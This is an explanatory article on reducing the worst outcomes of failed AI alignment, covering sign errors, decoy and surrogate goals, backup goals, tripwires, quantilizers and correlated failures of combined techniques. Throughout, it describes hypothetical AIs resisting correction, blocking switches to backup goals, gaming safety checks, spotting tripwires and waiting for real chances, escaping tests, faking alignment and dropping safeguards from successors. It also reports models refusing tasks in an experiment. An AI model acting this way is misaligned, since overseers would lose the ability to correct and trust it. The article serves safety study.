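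Baumann quotes a different solution from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, who suggests picking two excellent outcomes, scoring one at 1 and the other at −1, and giving everything else 0. Under certain assumptions about what the AI can bring about, both maximising and minimising this score lead to something good. But designers would have to describe both outcomes correctly, and an error in either description could cause a near miss even if the sign stayed the same.

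### What a partial failure would produce

Yudkowsky prefers to leave the dangerous information out of the AI's goals. The table compares what different approaches would probably produce if an error reversed their goal or training signal.

| Approach | Likely result of a reversal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit human values | The worst state by human standards | Yudkowsky's argument |
| Learning all human values | The same, as far as the AI has learned them | Yudkowsky's argument |
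| Feedback with one label for death and everything worse | Something with that label, most likely death | Inference from Yudkowsky's proposal |
| A character trained from a written constitution | A model that breaks its rules, perhaps unevenly | Inference from experiments on other kinds of training |
| A limited task, with no model of human values in the goal | At worst, something like paperclips | Yudkowsky's argument |

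Yudkowsky argues that an AI that learns human values is no safer than one that has them written in, because anything with enough information to identify the best states can also identify the worst. He therefore advises against making general value learning the goal of an early AI. Gloor leaves open whether an explicit description of the AI's goal would fail worse than *indirect normativity*, which defines the goal by a procedure, such as working out what people would want after long reflection. An AI still learning values would presumably have only a rough idea of the worst state, so reversing its goal early might do less harm than reversing it later.

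Training on human feedback could be safer if the people who label examples give death and anything worse the same "bad" label. An AI whose goal was reversed would then have no reason to prefer torment to killing, and killing is probably easier.

A reader of Yudkowsky's article objected that an AI with the single label would be indifferent if forced to choose between human extinction and something worse, and wouldn't help a severely ill person who was begging to die. Another reader doubted that anyone can learn what people value without learning equally well what they don't. For example, finding out whether someone values being free of pain requires comparing it with being in pain. Yudkowsky accepts that subtle mistakes might still lead an AI with the single label to the full value function.

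Language models learn during pretraining that people fear some things more than death, so a model would still represent that distinction even if a single label left it out of the reward.

Companies can also train a model's character from a written *constitution*, a set of principles for how it should behave. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes a version in which one AI scores another's answers according to the constitution. The paper doesn't discuss what would happen if the scores were reversed. A constitution that described the worst possible acts in detail, and told the scoring AI to penalise them most, would presumably make a reversal worse, as the rule about explicit text did in 2019.

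Still, a reversed constitution would produce a badly behaved character rather than an agent maximising an exact −V. Models with emergent misalignment misbehave unevenly and without a consistent aim, and this character might too. A constitution could also follow Yudkowsky's principle by describing good conduct at length and putting all serious harms into one forbidden category. The model would then be somewhat less able to choose well when every option is bad.

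The limited-task design keeps an AI's goal furthest from any description of what people dread. Yudkowsky calls it a *Task AGI*, an AI that carries out particular tasks and avoids affecting anything else unless its operators have approved the effect. It doesn't need a description of what people dread, because it tries to avoid all unapproved effects. Reversing its goal therefore wouldn't make it aim for anything worse than a world turned into paperclips. It could still destroy the world, and it would be less useful than an AI that could work out which side effects people would welcome. A Task AGI built from a language model would also be less separated from what people dread than Yudkowsky intended, since the model would have learned what that is even if its goal didn't mention it.

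*Corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, might limit the damage from any of these errors. Gloor asks whether it would reduce the risk of astronomical suffering but doesn't answer. It would seem to help if people noticed the error in time and the error left that willingness intact. But if accepting correction were a term in the value function, reversing the whole function could make the AI resist correction. An AI that accepted correction from anyone who controlled it would also be dangerous, since that could include a cruel ruler.

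An AI that cared about more kinds of beings would have more victims if an error reversed its values, as in Tomasik's example of the insects. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide warns for this reason that persuading people to care about more kinds of beings may not be robustly positive. But an AI that cared only about people might let vast numbers of other minds suffer even if it worked as intended. If wider concern made both a near miss and full success ten times as important, the threshold in the break-even model would rise from 0.45 to only about 0.50, assuming the three quantities started at 1, 10 and 10. For someone who counts only suffering, it would rise from 0.90 to 0.99.

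### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals closely resemble Yudkowsky's decoy but are designed specifically to counter threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann published it as *surrogate goals* in 2017, and Yudkowsky had a similar idea independently.

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays. She changes her values so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres in diameter. If all goes well, Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, because she now dreads the sphere. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he only makes a harmless metal sphere.

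For this to work, the new goal must not distract Alice from her other aims, so she chooses something that hardly ever occurs. Bob must not be able to harm both goals with one action, and he must believe that Alice really has the new goal. Threatening the sphere should also be about as attractive to him as threatening her life. If it is much less attractive, he might punish Alice for trying to change her values, and if it is more so, she invites more extortion.

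Making the two threats equally attractive is hard because, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Bob may know things that Alice doesn't. If he has no access to platinum, for example, he will still threaten her life. Alice could choose a goal that is easier to threaten, but she would then lose more to extortion.

Baumann also sees a conflict between making the goal believable and keeping it harmless. People work out what others value partly by watching what they do. Alice looks both ways before crossing the road, which shows that she wants to live, but she never does anything about platinum spheres. To convince Bob that she cares about them, she might have to waste money preventing them. An AI might avoid this problem by letting other agents inspect its goals directly.

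Baumann's most elegant version of the decoy is a *dormant* goal, which makes Alice care about the sphere only if somebody creates it to carry out a threat. This keeps the goal from distracting her, provided that she can tell a threat from an ordinary offer of trade. It is the best version against extortion, but it would probably do nothing against a sign error. A reversed AI couldn't satisfy its dislike of V by making spheres on its own initiative, because these wouldn't count.

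DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* includes surrogate goals in a larger class of measures that change how agents bargain so that all of them end up better off, whatever strategies they started with. Another example is an agreement to simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting it. With either measure, failed negotiations would do less harm, so an agent might be less cautious and demand more, and the others might refuse to take part for that reason.

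DiGiovanni also worries that safety rules could accidentally block surrogate goals. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, even if one could prevent further harm. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone. But this exception would give a misaligned AI an excuse to change its values, so developers would have to define it very narrowly.

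### A test with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens a person the model represents. In one, a fraudulent company wants David, a restaurant owner, to buy an entry in its online directory. The company's ordinary threat is to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him, and its surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

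The researchers first had to change how the models reacted to threats in general. Some never gave in, which would have made the test trivial, while others gave in even to pointless threats, such as one to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas. With suitable instructions, the models reacted in a variety of ways. The researchers then asked for 20 answers to each threat and compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
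- Fine-tuning taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure had the model check for a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and then answer the translation in a fresh conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals.
- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

Fine-tuning came closest to equal treatment, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning and over 10 for the simple prompt when the models didn't write out their reasoning. The prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard ability tests, apparently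 because it refused to answer more often, but GPT-4's scores didn't fall.

In the three-step procedure, GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats and produced usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. All the models were old by 2026, and they could only give in or refuse. In real negotiations, they could also take precautions, make a counteroffer or call the police, which would make it less clear what counts as the same response to both threats.

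More importantly, the experiment tested only the target of the threats, so it doesn't show that extortionists would switch to threatening to burn money. An extortionist has no reason to switch if the model treats the two threats alike. The researchers suggest making the model slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but this could harm the user if the extortionist doesn't know about the surrogate goal.

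### Backup goals and dummy goals

Gloor's *fail-safe* measures are meant to reduce suffering if people lose control of an AI. He thinks this could be easier than full alignment because it only requires avoiding a set of very bad outcomes rather than reaching one very good one. People with different moral views could also support these measures, since hardly anyone wants a failed AI to cause more suffering than necessary.

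Gloor recommends solving the worst problems first. If researchers fixed sign errors and the most harmful misconceptions about sentient minds before making AIs care about people at all, further progress would be unlikely to lead to the worst near misses. But it is hard to know which problems are worst before anyone has built such an AI. Gloor also warns that work on a dangerous type of AI could speed up its development.

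Reinforcement learners might be one such type. An AI that seized its own reward signal and set it to the maximum would have vast resources to spare, like Gloor's AI guarding a single paperclip. Gloor therefore thinks that finding ways to interrupt reinforcement learners is especially valuable, even if nobody can align them fully.

A *backup goal* takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. It is simpler and less ambitious than the main goal, which makes very bad outcomes less likely. Designers would have to agree on the checks and ensure the switch happens at the right time. The AI would give up a good future for a merely tolerable one if a check wrongly found a fault in a well-aligned AI, and the backup would never start if the check missed a real fault. A subtle near miss would be especially hard to detect, because the AI could sincerely judge unhappy creatures to be happy.

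An AI would also have a reason to stop the switch, since its main goal would suffer. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* mentions writing both goals into one value function with a condition to avoid this: pursue the main goal unless the check fails, in which case pursue the backup. Switching would then be part of the AI's goal. But the AI might still try to influence the check if one branch offered a much higher score than the other.

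Some of the other measures in *Focus areas* conflict with Yudkowsky's principle. For example, designers could include in the AI's goal a prohibition on causing suffering that outweighs everything else. If an error reversed it, the AI's overriding goal would be to cause suffering. A separate network that detects suffering and shuts the AI down would probably do less harm if it failed. If its output were reversed, it would shut the AI down when nothing was wrong and leave it running when something was, but the AI wouldn't gain a new goal. It therefore seems safer to use knowledge of suffering to trigger a shutdown than to define a goal.

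*Focus areas* also suggests *tripwires*, which are tempting but fake opportunities to do something forbidden, such as gaining power through extortion. Trying to take one shuts the AI down. A very capable AI could recognise the trap and behave well until it found a real opportunity.

*Dummy goals* are for AIs that researchers are still testing. If a test system unexpectedly became very powerful and escaped, nobody could expect it to have human values, so Gloor proposes giving it a goal that would do comparatively little harm. The goal should be easy to program and interesting enough to measure progress in intelligence. *Focus areas* adds that the test environment could avoid anything that requires the AI to model other minds, because knowing how minds work could help it extort people or lead it to simulate beings that suffer.

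The drawback is that researchers would learn less about the system they want to use. They can't find out whether an AI understands people by testing it only on puzzles unrelated to people. Current language models learn about people from the start of their training, so isolating an AI this way would require building it very differently. A research group that doesn't worry about its system escaping also has little reason to use a dummy goal, as Gloor acknowledges.

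### Quantilizers

Many near misses do little harm until an AI optimises very hard, so another approach is to make it stop short of the best-scoring option. Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* to do this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI meant to make money on the stock market. If its value function doesn't mention market crashes, a maximiser won't take into account whether it causes one.

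A quantilizer starts with a set of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as those a human trader might take, and a probability for each. It ranks the actions by the value function and chooses at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to those probabilities. If q is 0.1, it chooses from the top tenth.

Suppose the original set has 1,000 equally likely plans, and an error in the value function gives the highest score to one that would be a disaster. A maximiser always picks it. A person choosing at random would pick it 0.1 per cent of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses at random from the top 100 plans, so it picks the disaster 1 per cent of the time. With q = 0.01, the chance is 10 per cent.

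A quantilizer takes any given action with at most 1/q times its probability under the original distribution. If actions cause harm that the value function leaves out, the expected harm is therefore also at most 1/q times what it would be if actions were sampled from the original distribution. Designers don't have to know which actions are dangerous, as long as those actions are rare enough in that distribution.

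The same limit applies if the sign is reversed. The quantilizer would then choose at random from the lowest-scoring tenth of the plans, which would be bad plans that a human trader might occasionally make, not the worst plans anyone could conceive of. Unlike Yudkowsky's decoy, this protection works whichever part of the value function an error reverses, provided the error leaves the original set of plans and the random choice intact.

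*Embedded Agency* (2019) identifies several weaknesses in quantilizers. It is unclear where a trustworthy set of actions would come from, how to estimate the hidden harms, or how to choose an acceptable level of risk. Developers would be tempted to lower q, because optimising harder appears to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to make its successor a quantilizer. Its trusted set could include a plan to build a maximiser, and that plan might score very well.

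Risk also adds up over many decisions, so even a 1 per cent chance of disaster per plan becomes serious. The method limits what an AI can achieve, because it only does things that people would have had some chance of doing themselves. If only one plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose such a plan at most once in 100,000 attempts.

### Do combined techniques fail together?

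Developers could combine several of these measures and hope that at least one works, which engineers call *defence in depth*. This helps much more if the techniques fail independently. Dung and Mai point out that ten techniques that always failed together would be no safer than one.

Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that could defeat them. RLHF, training from AI feedback, and *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, turned out to share five of the seven:

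- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Narrow training on bad examples causes emergent misalignment.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

These are also among the easiest techniques to add to existing models. Techniques with fewer weaknesses tend to require bigger sacrifices. *Scientist AI*, for example, would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai think it would avoid most of the problems. But it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it.

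They are more hopeful about combining two other techniques. In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model. *Representation engineering* changes a model's internal activity and might prevent emergent misalignment. Each covers most of the other's weaknesses, but both could fail if the model generalises dangerously from its training. Nobody knows whether debate works well in practice.

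Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of their judgements are uncertain. For example, in their table they mark *iterated amplification*, in which a person repeatedly breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They also consider only whether a technique would fail, not how bad the failure would be. Severity matters for near misses because a technique that often fails harmlessly could be better than one that rarely fails but makes an AI seek out suffering when it does.

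They didn't examine decoys, backup goals or quantilizers, but all three also seem to fail if the AI removes them from itself or leaves them out of its successor. Yudkowsky raises this problem for W, *Focus areas* for safety constraints in general, and *Embedded Agency* for quantilizers. An AI with all three might therefore lose them in a single redesign. Keeping dangerous information out of the AI altogether would not fail in this way, although a capable AI might acquire the information later.

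### Use by developers

Developers combine safety techniques, an approach known as defence in depth. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse and that OpenAI lists it as a core principle. Anthropic uses inoculation prompting, but not to limit the harm an AI would do if an error reversed its values.

There is much less evidence that developers use measures designed for the worst failures. None of the works on surrogate goals, backup goals or quantilizers discussed here reports that an AI company has adopted one. Oesterheld and colleagues received computing credits from OpenAI and free access to Anthropic's models, but the experiment was their own. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk was still planning how to persuade AI companies to keep the option of surrogate goals open. Companies may have tested such measures without publishing the results.
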